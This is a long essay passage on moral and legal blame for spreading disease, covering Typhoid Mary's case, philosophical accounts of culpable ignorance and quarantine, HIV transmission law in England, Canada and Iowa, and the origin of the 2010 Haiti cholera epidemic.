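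In June 1909 she asked a court to free her. Her lawyer, George Francis O'Neill, argued that she had never been ill and had never had a hearing. *The Budapest Congress* (1909), a news column in a medical review, reports that in the decision of July 16, Justice Erlanger expressed sympathy but would not take responsibility for releasing her, because the court had to protect the community. He allowed her to apply again after further examination.

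A new health commissioner, Ernst Lederle, released her in February 1910. She promised to report regularly and never again to cook or handle other people's food. The New York Times' *Typhoid Mary Has Reappeared* (1915) says she returned after about three months to complain that the city had taken away her living and should be responsible for it. The city found her work as a laundress, which paid much less, and later lost track of her. Soper says she was missing for nearly five years, while the New York Times says a little over two. Long says she sued the city for damages in 1911, which suggests that she did not go into hiding straight away. Around the same time, O'Neill said if the Board of Health could confine her on a doctor's word, it could do the same to thousands of people who had once had typhoid.

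In the autumn of 1914 Mallon took a job as a cook at the Sloane Hospital for Women in Manhattan, under the name Mrs. Brown. About three months passed without incident. Then 25 of the 281 people who ate the hospital's food came down with typhoid in January and February 1915. Most of the 25 were nurses and other staff. Her fellow servants jokingly called her "Typhoid Mary", and Soper says the joke led the authorities to her. She fled, but they found her in a house on Long Island and took her back to North Brother Island by force. She lived there for another 23 years. From 1918 she had a paid job in the island's hospital and permission to leave for day trips.

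### Counting the infections

The cases Soper describes from before Mallon's first arrest add up to 23, but he gives the total as 26 in the same article and in his statement to the court. Fenigsohn reports Leavitt's figure as 22. *Bacilli Carriers and Their Relation to Public Health*, an early medical account, gives about twenty cases in nine families. Adding the 25 cases at Sloane to Leavitt's figure gives a total of 47, including three deaths.

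Soper counted 51 cases in ten outbreaks. That total matches the 23 he describes, the 25 at Sloane and three more that he attributed to Mallon in 1914, two in a New Jersey sanatorium and one in a New York household. He had reconstructed only fragments of her life in those years and said only that she "seems" to have caused the two New Jersey cases. He thought the true total was much higher, but he was guessing about years he could not trace.

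Even the lower total depends on circumstantial evidence. Bacteriologists could show that Mallon carried typhoid, but they could not prove that a given patient had caught it from her. Long points out that any of these people could have caught it from contaminated water or from somebody else. Coincidence seems unlikely at Oyster Bay and Sloane, where many people who ate in the same place fell ill within weeks, but it is much more plausible for the visitor at Mamaroneck.

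### What she knew

*The typhoid Mary legacy*, a 2026 study of typhoid carriers in England and Wales, describes Mallon as a cook who "unknowingly" spread the disease and attributes at least 51 cases to her. Soper, who counted the same 51, wrote of her later years that she "knew that when she cooked she killed people", but neither description fits her whole career.

Before 1907 Mallon had no reason to suspect herself. Soper thought she must have noticed that typhoid followed her and might have wondered whether she was the cause. But doctors and other investigators had looked into several of the outbreaks and found other explanations. Typhoid was also common, with 3,000 to 4,500 new cases in New York City over the same period, according to Long. Soper accepted that if she was the source, she was innocent.

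After the first interview she knew what Soper suspected, and over the next three years she heard it from many doctors. She gave her reasons for doubting them in a letter of June 1909, which PBS published as *In Her Own Words*. Officials had told her first that the bacteria were in her intestinal tract, then in the muscles of her bowels and finally in her gallbladder. They gave her a drug she knew as a treatment for kidney trouble. They proposed to remove her gallbladder, and when she refused, one of the doctors conceded that the operation might not have helped. (The department later followed five carriers who had the operation, and according to Long all five kept shedding bacteria.) In the letter she also called herself a "peep show for everybody".

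She also sought a second opinion. A friend took her samples to a private laboratory, which tested ten and found no typhoid in any of them. The department's laboratory found it in 120 of 163 samples. The private laboratory's samples were not fresh, and Mallon's shedding came and went, so its results were less surprising than they would be if each test had independently had the 26% chance of a negative result implied by the department's figures. In that case, ten negatives in a row would happen less than twice in a million tries. But in 1907 the department's laboratory had found nothing throughout August or between September 11 and October 14, and ten samples from a period like that could all be negative. A bacteriologist would have allowed for this, but to Mallon it would have looked as though the private laboratory had cleared her and the positive results came from the people holding her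 prisoner.

By 1915 Mallon had known for eight years that doctors considered her dangerous, and she knew she had promised not to cook, but she may not have believed the doctors. Her false name shows that she knew the city would stop her, but she might have used one even if she thought she was harmless. Leavitt, in *Typhoid Mary*, concludes that officials never convinced her that the danger was real and lifelong, and Fenigsohn says that she considered herself healthy until she died. Soper claimed otherwise, but he inferred this from what she had been told, since all three of his attempts to interview her had failed. Long argues that she would have left the city if she had had the slightest suspicion, but this is weak evidence too, because New York was where she had friends and could find work.

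Leavitt quotes a fellow historian, Robert Joy, who said in 1994 that Mallon's return to cooking "verges on assault with the possibility of second degree murder". Under the *Model Penal Code*, she knowingly caused illness only if she was practically certain that her cooking would cause it. Even a carrier who accepted the diagnosis might not have been certain of that after cooking in one house for three years without a case. She was reckless if she recognised a substantial risk and took it anyway. If she had no doubt that she was healthy, she was at most negligent.

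### Blame for not knowing

Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) is the standard account of ignorance that results from an earlier fault. In her main example, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyesight. He did not know of the danger but would have known if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. Smith calls the earlier failure a "benighting act", in which a person misses a chance to learn something or makes it harder to learn. Whether the doctor is also to blame for the injury depends partly on whether he knew that neglecting his journals carried this kind of risk.

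Nothing Mallon did before 1907 looks like a benighting act, because nobody had offered her the information. Her refusal of Soper's tests does look like one, but officers detained her soon afterwards and no known case resulted from the refusal, so there was no later harm to blame her for. The most likely benighting act in the years before the Sloane outbreak is her disappearance. If she had kept reporting to the department, she would have had more chances to learn that she was still a carrier. Smith's account then requires a judgment about what Mallon thought she was giving up. If she was convinced that the department's tests were worthless, she did not think that avoiding them put anyone at risk.

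Michael Zimmerman, in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997), and Gideon Rosen, in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), argue that blame of this kind is much rarer than people suppose. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A person who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for it only if they are to blame for the ignorance.
2. They are to blame for the ignorance only if it results from something they did earlier and are to blame for.
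3. If they did the earlier thing out of ignorance too, the same question arises about that ignorance.
4. So the chain has to end in an act that the person knew was wrong when they did it.

On this view Mallon is not to blame for any of the outbreaks before 1907, which is also what Soper thought. In 1915 she may have knowingly done wrong, because she knew she was breaking a promise. But she had made the promise to get off an island where she thought the city had no right to keep her, and she may not have felt bound by it. Rosen also requires that the person act against their own judgment of what they ought to do, all things considered. If Mallon thought that she was healthy, that she needed a cook's wages and that she owed the city nothing, she was not acting against her own judgment. Rosen concludes that outsiders can seldom tell whether someone has done so, and so should seldom be confident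 in blaming them. That caution applies to Mallon, who left few letters, the longest written more than five years before the outbreak at Sloane.

William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that the chain can end somewhere else, because people can be to blame for their ignorance without ever having realised that they were doing wrong. They can be to blame if they could reasonably have been expected to remedy it, given their abilities and opportunities, but failed to do so because of vices such as arrogance, laziness or a refusal to listen. His example is Mr. Potter, the ruthless banker in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who thinks his business methods are acceptable. FitzPatrick was writing mainly about ignorance of right and wrong, but the same test can apply to ignorance of facts.

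In early 1907, Mallon could not reasonably have been expected to accept at once, from a stranger in her kitchen, that she was spreading a disease she had never knowingly had. By the second visit, when a physician was present, it was perhaps reasonable to expect her to take a test. By 1915 she had had years to learn more, and Soper describes her as unusually intelligent. But it is hard to identify a vice in how she responded. She had sent samples to another laboratory to check, which is more than most people would have thought to do. Her distrust of the department was stubborn, but it came partly from how the department had treated her.

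Neil Levy, in a 2009 reply to FitzPatrick, objected that we can reasonably expect people to do only what they can see some reason to do. Someone who is sure they already know the answer sees no reason to keep asking. This is a strong defence of someone who has never met a serious challenge to their beliefs. It helps Mallon less, because she had met many by 1915 and could have seen that the doctors might be right without accepting their conclusion.

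Suppose she thought there was one chance in ten that the doctors were right. If a carrier in the Sloane kitchen could be expected to infect 25 people, then by her own estimate working there would cause an average of 2.5 infections (0.1 × 25) and, with one patient in ten dying, 0.25 deaths. The benefit to her was a better wage and work she preferred. Anyone who saw the choice in these terms would have known it was wrong, so even Rosen and Zimmerman could blame her. If she never considered that the doctors might be right, Rosen and Zimmerman would excuse her, but FitzPatrick might not.

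The most plausible verdict on 1915 is therefore that Mallon was to blame for risking other people's lives, which is much less serious than knowingly killing them. Leavitt accepts that she was "not entirely blameless" but wants to share the blame more widely. The city had taken away Mallon's trade without training her for another that paid as well, and there was no welfare system to support her. These facts make her choice easier to understand and lessen the blame. They don't make the risk acceptable, because the nurses at Sloane weren't responsible for her situation, just as she wasn't responsible for being a carrier.

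### Restraining someone who is not to blame

The city could not have justified the first confinement as punishment, because Mallon had done nothing to deserve it. If it was justified, it must have been because of the danger she posed. Philosophers use the term "innocent threats" for people who endanger others through no fault of their own, such as the growing baby in Judith Jarvis Thomson's example of the trapped woman.

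In *Self-Defense* (1991), Thomson imagines that a villain pushes a man off a cliff above your house. The man will land on you and kill you unless you tilt your awning, which would deflect him onto the road, where he would die. Thomson thinks you may tilt it because he is about to infringe your right not to be killed, whether or not he is at fault. Michael Otsuka disagreed in *Killing the Innocent in Self-Defense* (1994). He argued that the falling man has no more control over what is happening than a bystander. It would be wrong to kill a bystander to save yourself, so Otsuka concludes it is also wrong to kill the falling man. He extends the argument to attackers who are not responsible for what they do.

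Jeff McMahan takes a position between these two. He argues that people lose their protection against defensive harm when they are morally responsible for a wrongful threat, even if they are not to blame for it. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005), he compares a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control with a man whose phone somebody has secretly rigged to set off a bomb. The driver is responsible enough to lose his protection, because he chose an activity he knew carried a small risk of killing someone. The man with the phone is not, because nobody could expect a phone call to be dangerous.

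Before 1907 Mallon was like the man with the phone, since cooking dinner did not seem risky. After the warning she was at least as responsible as the driver. On McMahan's view, warning a carrier changes what others may do to her, even if she does not believe the warning, provided she has good reason to take the risk seriously. On Thomson's view the warning makes no difference, because the people Mallon cooked for had the same right not to be killed before it as after it.

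All three philosophers write mainly about killing in self-defence. Confinement is a lesser harm, and most people think it is acceptable to impose some burdens even on a bystander to save lives. Otsuka's argument therefore does not rule out restraining Mallon. But the falling man will kill you within seconds and there is no gentler way to stop him, whereas Mallon endangered hardly anyone unless she prepared their food. Self-defence permits only necessary harm, and keeping her out of kitchens may have been enough.

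Derk Pereboom, in *Living Without Free Will* (2001), and Gregg Caruso, in *Rejecting Retributivism* (2021), work out such limits in more detail. Both doubt that anyone has the kind of free will that would make them deserve punishment, so they justify locking up dangerous criminals by comparing it to quarantine. If the state may isolate a person who is not to blame for having a deadly infection, it may also isolate a violent offender, whether or not the offender deserves it. By the same comparison, the state may not restrain offenders more than safety requires or make conditions harsher than necessary, and it should try to make release possible. Caruso adds that governments should deal with the social causes of crime, much as they deal with the causes of disease.

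Pereboom and Caruso treat the quarantine of carriers as an easy case and argue from it about crime. By their standards, New York handled Mallon's case badly. A short detention in 1907 was defensible, because she refused every test and was about to move to another household. Once the health department knew what she carried, it had milder options. Long quotes Milton Rosenau of the U.S. Public Health Service, who said that restricting what a carrier did was enough and imprisonment was unnecessary. The department did not try this until 1910, and then it offered her little help in earning a living another way.

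In 1915 the department had a much stronger case, since it had tried the milder measure and 25 people had fallen ill. Yet restraint was needed only to the extent that she was likely to cook again, and for a woman in her forties that did not obviously justify confinement for life. The day trips that officials allowed her from 1918 suggest that they did not think her mere presence in the city was dangerous. In 1919 Soper gave a different kind of reason, writing that she had lost whatever rights she had once had as an innocent victim because she had abused her parole. A quarantine model can treat a broken promise as evidence about whether somebody will keep the next one, but it cannot justify confinement as a punishment for breaking it.

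### The carriers New York did not confine

*Typhoid Mary's tragic tale exposed the health impacts of 'super-spreaders'* (Strochlic, 2020) reports that officials had identified more than 400 other healthy carriers by the time Mallon died and had forced none of them into confinement. Leavitt makes the more cautious claim that New York did not isolate all the carriers who disobeyed. The health department kept a list of known carriers, taught them hygiene and barred them from preparing food for others. It subsidised the income of some who had trouble finding work.

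Officials had practical reasons for this leniency. Charles Chapin, the health superintendent of Providence, Rhode Island, estimated in 1910 that isolating carriers would mean confining 6,000 new ones every year. Officials could find only a small fraction of them, and Chapin argued that confining that fraction would be "practically useless, and therefore unjust". He was right about typhoid in general, because a few hundred detentions would hardly have affected the number of cases. The argument is weaker for a carrier who insists on cooking, because removing her from a kitchen does a great deal to protect the people who eat there, even if it barely changes the national total. Chapin himself thought it was probably wise to forbid carriers to work as cooks, waitresses or milk dealers.

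A theory that bases restraint on danger fits the treatment of most of the 400. They agreed not to handle food, so they were less dangerous than Mallon and did not need to be confined. Soper told the New York Times in 1915 that other carriers need not be shut up if they would "act intelligently".

The city's treatment of carriers who broke the rules is harder to explain. Fenigsohn reports that at least three other carriers repeatedly went back to handling food, that some of them infected more people than Mallon did, and that the city never forcibly confined them. Long recounts that in 1924 a judge convicted a bakery owner of breaking his agreement not to handle food but said that he could not legally send the man to jail on account of his health. By then Mallon, whom no court had convicted of anything, had spent nine years in her second confinement.

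If some of the others infected more people than Mallon did, danger does not explain the difference. Blame does not explain it either, because Fenigsohn says that the other three seemed more willing than Mallon to admit that they were dangerous. If they meant it, they handled food knowing that they might kill someone, which under every theory of culpable ignorance would make them more blameworthy than a woman who thought she was healthy. Officials might have replied that a carrier who admits the danger is more likely to take precautions, but these men had already gone back to handling food more than once.

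Some of the difference came from who they were. The three were men with families, while Mallon was a single Irish woman in domestic service. According to Fenigsohn's summary, Leavitt's book attributes much of her treatment to prejudice against her sex, class and background. She was also the first carrier the city had identified and by far the most famous. Leavitt thinks officials chose to make an example of her. Pereboom and Caruso's model does not permit this, because it would mean confining her for longer than the danger she posed required, in order to influence other people.

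If the model had been applied evenly, all of them would probably have been banned from handling food, checked regularly and given enough money to make the ban bearable, with confinement only for those who kept breaking it, and only while they seemed likely to do so again. This need not have cost the city more than holding Mallon. In her 1909 letter, she says the health commissioner at the time had called her "a very expensive woman" to keep.

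## HIV transmission: when the law makes knowledge the dividing line

No court ever convicted Mary Mallon of infecting anyone, but courts have convicted people with HIV for infecting a sexual partner and even for exposing a partner who stayed healthy. In the English, Canadian and Iowan cases described here, the crime depended on the accused knowing that they had the virus. HIV can cause no symptoms for years, so people often learn of it only from a test, and the date of the result can decide whether someone who passed on the virus committed a crime.

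### Reckless infection in England

Mohammed Dica learned in December 1995 that he had HIV. He later had unprotected sex with two women, both of whom tested positive. One said he had refused to use condoms, telling her that he had had a vasectomy. Dica told the police that both women had known about his infection. The prosecution charged him with recklessly inflicting grievous bodily harm under an 1861 statute, without claiming that he wanted to infect the women, and a jury convicted him in 2003.

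On appeal, Dica's lawyers relied on a Victorian case in which a man named Clarence, who knew he had gonorrhoea, infected his wife without telling her. The judges quashed Clarence's conviction by nine votes to four, partly because they thought inflicting harm required an assault and partly because they thought a wife could not refuse her husband sex. The Court of Appeal, in *R v Dica* (2004), held that later decisions had overturned this reasoning and that a court would now uphold Clarence's conviction.

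The judges still quashed Dica's conviction and ordered a new trial. The trial judge had ruled that the women's consent was irrelevant even if they had known about the HIV, so the jury never considered it. The appeal judges separated consent to sex from consent to the risk of disease. A woman who does not know that her long-term partner has HIV consents to the sex, so he has not raped her, but she does not consent to the risk. If she knows about the risk and accepts it, he has a defence. Without that defence, the judges said, the law would interfere with a Roman Catholic couple who know that one of them has HIV but whose consciences forbid condoms. Consent is no defence for someone who sets out to infect a partner.

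The following year, the same court had to decide how much a partner must know. Feston Konzani knew he had HIV and had unprotected sex with three women without telling them, and all three caught it (LawTeacher's *R v Konzani* (2021) summarises the facts). He argued that they had accepted the risk by agreeing to unprotected sex, or at least that he honestly believed they had. The judges rejected this argument, though it has some force because most adults know that unprotected sex can spread infections. LCCSA's *R v Feston Konzani* (2005) reports that they required willing and informed consent to the specific risk of contracting HIV.

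The partner can learn of the infection without being told by the accused. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Intentional or Reckless Sexual Transmission of Infection*, the guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, gives the example of a partner who visits the accused in hospital while the accused is being treated for the infection. An accused person who claims to have honestly believed that the partner consented needs some evidence that the partner knew of the risk, thought about it and chose to take it.

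### Canada: a crime without an infection

Clato Mabior had sex with nine women at his house in Winnipeg without telling them he had HIV. He was receiving treatment and sometimes used condoms, and none of the women caught the virus. Prosecutors charged him with nine counts of aggravated sexual assault, which carries a maximum of life imprisonment.

The charge is much more serious than the English one because Canadian courts treat the deception as cancelling consent to the sex itself. Sex without consent is sexual assault, and the danger of HIV makes it aggravated. Under a 1998 decision, *R. v. Cuerrier*, the prosecution had to prove a dishonest act, which could be silence, and a "significant risk of serious bodily harm" to a partner who would have refused if they had known. Mabior's trial judge counted any risk as "significant", however small, while the provincial appeal court required a high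 one.

In *R. v. Mabior* (2012), the Supreme Court of Canada chose a standard between the two, a "realistic possibility of transmission". It decided that there is generally no such possibility if the person with HIV has a low viral load and uses a condom. Viral load is the number of copies of the virus in a millilitre of blood, and without treatment it ranges from 10,000 to a few million. The court counted a load below 1,500 as low and one below 50 as undetectable.

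The judges had evidence about each precaution separately. A review of 43 publications estimated the risk in high-income countries at 0.08% per sexual act. Other studies found that consistent condom use cut the risk by 80% and treatment cut it by 89 to 96%. The court called the risk with both precautions extremely low but did not calculate it. The table calculates it by multiplying these figures, assuming that each precaution works equally well with or without the other.

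| Precaution | Risk per act | Risk over 100 acts | Realistic possibility, according to the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,250 | 7.7% | Yes |
| Condom only | 1 in 6,250 | 1.6% | Yes |
| Treatment only | 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 31,000 | 0.3 to 0.9% | Yes |
| Both | 1 in 57,000 to 1 in 156,000 | 0.06 to 0.2% | No |

The court restored three convictions for encounters in which Mabior had a low viral load but did not use a condom. It acquitted him on a fourth count because he had used a condom. He had not challenged two other convictions, so he was left with five.

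The judges wanted a clear rule so that people could tell in advance whether they would be committing a crime. They also reasoned that a more serious harm can count as a significant risk at a lower probability. A New Brunswick court had earlier found that a 1 to 2.5% risk of transmitting hepatitis C was too low to be significant. Both of the judges' arguments are reasonable, but neither explains why the line should fall between treatment alone and treatment with a condom. The HIV Legal Network's *HIV non-disclosure and the criminal law* (2013) objected that the court had set a very low threshold for a realistic possibility.

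### Iowa: what "could" means

In June 2008 Nick Rhoades met a man online and went to his home in Cedar Falls, Iowa. They had oral sex without a condom and anal sex with one. Rhoades had known since 1998 that he had HIV, but his profile said he was HIV negative. His doctor had told him that spring that his viral load was undetectable. There is no record that the other man caught the virus.

Iowa had an offence called "criminal transmission" of HIV that did not require the virus to be transmitted. A person committed it if they knew they had HIV and intentionally exposed someone to a bodily fluid in a way that "could" pass it on. Informed consent was a defence. Rhoades pleaded guilty in 2009 and received a sentence of up to 25 years, which the judge later suspended, imposing five years' probation instead.

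Nick Rhoades had admitted in court that he knew he had HIV and that the other man did not know this. In *Nick Rhoades vs. State of Iowa* (2014), the Iowa Supreme Court considered whether the facts he had admitted amounted to the offence. The majority held that transmission had to be reasonably possible. A bare possibility was not enough, and the majority quoted another court's remark that a meteor could "possibly" hit a particular house tonight. In earlier cases the court had treated it as common knowledge that sex can transmit HIV. The majority would no longer do so for a man in Rhoades's position, because treatment had advanced so much between 2003 and 2008.

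Justice Zager dissented, pointing out that the condom might have failed and that, under the court's own precedent, unprotected oral sex had been enough for a guilty plea. The majority set the conviction aside but gave prosecutors a chance to supply the missing facts. In October 2014 the prosecutors instead asked a judge to drop the charges, according to POZ's *Charges Dropped in Nick Rhoades Iowa Criminalization Case* (2014).

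### The same conduct under three rules

The table applies the three rules to five people with HIV. "Silent" means that the person does not tell their partner about the infection.

| Conduct and result | England | Canada after *Mabior* | Iowa before its 2014 reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows, untreated, no condom, silent; partner infected | Reckless grievous bodily harm | Aggravated sexual assault | Criminal transmission |
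| The same, but partner not infected | No offence without intent to infect | Aggravated sexual assault | Criminal transmission |
| Knows, low viral load, condom, silent; partner not infected | No offence without intent to infect | No offence | An offence only if transmission was reasonably possible |
| Knows, no condom, tells partner, who accepts the risk; partner infected | Consent is a defence | No fraud | Consent is a defence |
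| Has no idea, no condom; partner infected | No offence | No offence | No offence |

In Canada, the person in the second row could be sentenced to life in prison without having harmed anyone's health, while the person in the last row commits no crime despite giving someone a lifelong infection. A court could defend this by saying that only the person in the second row deceived anyone, by staying silent. The Canadian judges described the wrong as treating a partner as an object by denying them a choice. But that does not clearly explain why the risk of infection should matter so much, since a partner may want to know even when the risk is negligible. The judges answered that criminal law should not punish every lie that leads to sex.

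English courts treat the offence as one of bodily harm, so somebody has to suffer the harm. As with the two women who drove to see their fathers during lockdown, luck can then separate two people who behaved identically. Scottish prosecutors can charge someone who exposed a partner without infecting them, but COPFS's *Prosecution policy on the sexual transmission of infection* reserves this for exceptional cases, such as someone who repeatedly has unprotected sex with several partners, tells none of them and infects nobody through good fortune alone. (COPFS is the Crown Office and Procurator Fiscal Service, Scotland's public prosecutor.)

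### Suspicion without a test

Prosecutors usually prove knowledge by showing that a doctor had told the accused the diagnosis. Suppose a couple start having unprotected sex in January, the man learns in June that he has HIV, and the woman tests positive in December. Even if he said nothing after June, the Crown Prosecution Service expects there will usually be too little evidence to charge him, because he may have infected her before he knew he had HIV. She may also have infected him. Comparing the two viruses genetically can rule out a link between them, but according to COPFS it cannot prove that one person infected the other or show who infected whom.

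A person can sometimes know without a test. Lawyers use the term "wilful blindness" for deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one already has strong reason to believe. The English and Scottish guidance lists similar evidence that might be enough:

- a clinician gave a preliminary diagnosis and recommended a test to confirm it, but the person never took one;
- the person had such clear symptoms that they must have known they had an infection they could pass on;
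- a former partner tested positive, and the person was aware of this and must have been the source.

According to COPFS, simply refusing a routine screening test is unlikely to be enough. aidsmap's *Guidelines on prosecuting criminal HIV transmission for England & Wales finally published* gives the example of a person who refuses a test that a clinician has explicitly advised because of symptoms.

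Mere suspicion therefore does not count as knowledge. This is surprising, because awareness of a risk is ordinarily enough for recklessness, as it was for the cook who noticed a smell. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks they may well have HIV and has unprotected sex is reckless too. John Spencer, a Cambridge law professor whose articles the judges in *Dica* praised, argued for liability when people infect others with a grave disease that they know they "have, or may have". But the guidance for prosecutors requires that the accused knew they were infected.

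A partner may face the same risk whether or not the other person knows they have HIV. Someone who has a 20% chance of having untreated HIV and uses no condom exposes a partner to a 0.016% risk per act (0.2 × 0.08%). Someone who knows they have untreated HIV and uses a condom poses the same risk, because the condom prevents 80% of transmissions. Under *Mabior*, the second person could be guilty of aggravated sexual assault for not disclosing their HIV, whereas the first has no diagnosis to disclose.

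There are practical reasons to require more than suspicion. The judges in *Dica* noted that a significant proportion of sexually active young women, and many young men, had chlamydia. If knowing that one might be infected were enough for a conviction, much ordinary sex could become criminal. Doctors also record diagnoses, whereas a jury would have to guess when a suspicion became strong enough. These reasons support a high threshold for suspicion, but they do not show that someone who strongly suspects an infection is blameless.

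Even after a diagnosis, a person's state of mind can be in doubt. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider whether the accused received poor advice or was in shock when a doctor explained the infection. A modern Mary Mallon, who had heard the diagnosis many times and rejected it, would be hard to prosecute. Prosecutors could easily prove what doctors had told her, but they would also have to prove that she foresaw the risk of infecting someone.

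### What treatment changes

Treatment has weakened the link between knowing one has HIV and being a danger to others. In 2008 a Swiss federal commission announced that people with an undetectable viral load were not sexually infectious. An expert witness in *Mabior* disputed this and said more research was needed. The Crown Prosecution Service now accepts a medical consensus that such people pose no risk of transmission, even without condoms, and treats an undetectable load as an appropriate safeguard. It says treatment gives the vast majority of patients an undetectable load.

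People start this treatment after testing positive for HIV. Those who respond well to it do not infect their partners, so sexual transmission comes from people who do not know they have HIV and from people who know but are untreated or whose treatment has not yet worked. A law that requires knowledge can directly deter only those who know. The people without symptoms in Fraser and colleagues' estimate for HIV are a different group from those who do not know, since some of them may have been tested.

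### Whether the rule discourages testing

HIV organisations told the judges in *Dica* that criminal liability could harm public health by discouraging people from seeking advice. The judges noted the point but left any change in the law to Parliament. Scottish prosecutors heard a similar concern after a 2010 case that included charges of exposure without infection. The concern is that people may avoid testing because they are unlikely to become guilty of recklessly transmitting HIV if they have never been tested, and a test creates a medical record that may later help to convict them.

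An invented example shows how much the law would have to deter testing to cancel its own benefit. Suppose that 1,000 people in a city have HIV and 900 of them know it. Of those 900, 850 have an undetectable viral load and infect nobody, and the other 50 infect two people a year between them. The 100 who do not know infect six people a year. If fear of prosecution halves transmission by those who know, it prevents one infection a year. But if the same fear keeps 17 of the 900 (just under 2%) from getting tested and treated, and they transmit at the same rate as others who do not know, they cause about one infection a year (17 × 0.06), which cancels the benefit.

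The result depends heavily on treatment. If 400 of the 900 were untreated and infected others at the same rate as before, they would cause 16 infections a year. If the law halved that number, it would prevent eight infections, and it would have to keep more than 130 people from testing to cancel the benefit. Prosecution was therefore easier to justify on public health grounds when treatment was scarce or less effective, provided prosecution changed people's behaviour at all.

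Defenders of prosecution have a good answer to the claim that the law punishes people for taking a test. In England, a person who tests positive can avoid committing the offence by telling partners, taking appropriate precautions or keeping an undetectable viral load. Testing is the usual route to treatment, so it can make a person legally safer as well as healthier. This answer is weaker in Canada, where under *Mabior* a man with a low viral load who used no condom could still face a life sentence. It also depends on people knowing the details of the law, and a frightened person may have heard only that someone with HIV went to prison.

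Spencer argued that infecting an unsuspecting person with a grave disease is needless and callous when one could easily reduce the risk, and that this justifies liability unless there are strong reasons against it. His case for prosecution does not depend on deterrence. Weait (2005), in *Knowledge, autonomy and consent*, replied that liability for reckless non-disclosure covers too many people and risks doing more harm than good. He would treat unintentional transmission as a public health matter. The National AIDS Trust, in *Public Policy Announced on the Criminal Prosecution of Sexually Transmitted Infections*, also opposes prosecution for reckless transmission, partly because it increases stigma.

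Spencer is persuasive about Dica, if the women's account is true. They trusted a man who knew what he was exposing them to and, according to one of them, insisted on unprotected sex. Spencer's argument gives little support for punishing someone like Rhoades, who took precautions that make transmission very unlikely. It also does not show that prosecution reduces infections. Anyone who defends prosecution as a way to protect the public needs evidence that it prevents more infections than it causes by discouraging testing. If the aim is instead justice for deceived partners, defenders can accept some harm to public health, but they should say how much.

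### Reforms since the cases

In 1993 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended that the law allow both intentional and reckless transmission to be treated as crimes. The British Home Office rejected this in 1998 and proposed to punish only people who transmitted a disease intending to cause serious injury. Parliament did not enact that proposal, and the judges in *Dica* later interpreted the 1861 statute to cover reckless transmission as well.

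Later changes in England came mainly through prosecutors. From 2019 the National AIDS Trust worked with the Crown Prosecution Service to bring the guidance into line with medical knowledge. aidsmap's *U=U acknowledged in prosecutors' guidance in England and Wales* ("U=U" means "undetectable equals untransmittable") reports that cases should no longer go to court if a person has an undetectable viral load and knows that this prevents transmission. Parliament kept the consent defence in the Domestic Abuse Act 2021, which confirms that people generally cannot consent to serious harm but makes an exception for sexually transmitted infections if the partner knew or believed that the other person was infected.

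Iowa's governor signed a new HIV law on May 30, 2014, two weeks before the decision in *Rhoades*. According to Diener (2014), the law punishes only people who intend to spread HIV or act with "reckless disregard". People could no longer be punished just for exposing a partner while knowing they were infected.

In Canada, the judges in *Mabior* said courts could adapt the rule as treatment improved. By 2018, the Ontario Bar Association's *The New Legal Landscape for HIV Non Disclosure Cases* could cite newer court decisions, recommendations from the federal Department of Justice and a new policy for Ontario's prosecutors, all reflecting the scientific evidence on transmission.

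## Cholera in Haiti: an organisation that could have known

Courts in the HIV trials had to decide what one person knew. The cholera epidemic that began in Haiti in October 2010 killed more than 9,000 people and almost certainly came from a United Nations peacekeeping camp. Nobody has shown that anyone at the camp knew a soldier was carrying the disease. An inquiry found no individual or group at fault, and five years later the UN apologised.

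Cholera is a bacterial infection of the gut that causes severe diarrhoea and can kill an adult through dehydration in less than 12 hours. People usually catch it from water or food contaminated with faeces. As with SARS-CoV-2, many infected people never have symptoms.

### From Kathmandu to the Artibonite

The UN had kept a stabilisation mission, MINUSTAH, in Haiti since 2004 and sent more troops after the earthquake of January 2010. National contingents served for six months at a time. The replacement battalion from Nepal trained for three months in Kathmandu. Piarroux, Barrais and colleagues (2011) point out in *Understanding the Cholera Epidemic, Haiti* that a newspaper reported a cholera outbreak in Kathmandu on September 23, shortly before the troops left. In a later exchange of letters about that study, Pun, Piarroux and colleagues (2011) put the number of confirmed cases in Nepal at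 72 between August and October, with a peak from mid-September to early October.

Army doctors examined the soldiers before departure but tested stools only when "clinically indicated", according to *Final Report of the Independent Panel of Experts on the Cholera Outbreak* (Cravioto, Lanata and colleagues, 2011). A healthy carrier would therefore have passed. The soldiers then had ten days' leave with their families, when they could also have caught cholera. They reached their camp near the town of Mirebalais on October 9, 12 and 16.

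The camp stood above a stream that flows into the Artibonite, Haiti's largest river. Waste from the toilets went into six tanks through pipes that Cravioto and colleagues called haphazard. Some of the pipes ran over an open ditch that drained into the stream, and the whole area had flooded in 2008. A contractor emptied the tanks and trucked the waste to an open, unfenced pit on a nearby hill, which also took sewage from two other camps. Haitian epidemiologists who came in October saw a pipe discharging sewage from the camp into the river. Alston (2016), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights*, cites a book by the epidemiologist Ralph Frerichs, according to which the contractor's driver found the pit full on October 16 or 17 and dumped his load, much of which entered the stream. Cravioto's panel had heard of illegal dumping but could not confirm it.

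Villagers drank from the stream, and so did many people in Mirebalais, because the town's water network was under repair. The first known patient, a man who lived downstream of the camp, fell ill on October 12. On October 20 a hospital in St. Marc, near the coast, admitted 404 people, 44 of whom died. By noon the next day the lower valley had 3,020 cases and 129 deaths. People who fled the valley took the disease to other parts of the country. Alston gives the official toll as 9,145 deaths and 779,212 infections by May 2016, but the true number of deaths was probably higher.

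### Tracing the source

Some scientists thought that ocean currents had brought the bacteria from the Gulf of Mexico, or that a harmless local strain had mutated. To test whether people had instead brought cholera from abroad, Piarroux and his team visited the affected areas in November and collected daily case counts from 140 communes. Between October 20 and 28, communes downstream of the camp had about five times the risk of others (95% range 1.5 to 16.5), after allowing for population and location. Distance from Mirebalais made no detectable difference, although the nearest places should have suffered most if travellers had carried cholera down the valley by road. Seven communes at least 25 kilometres away had outbreaks at the same time, which is what a contaminated river would cause.

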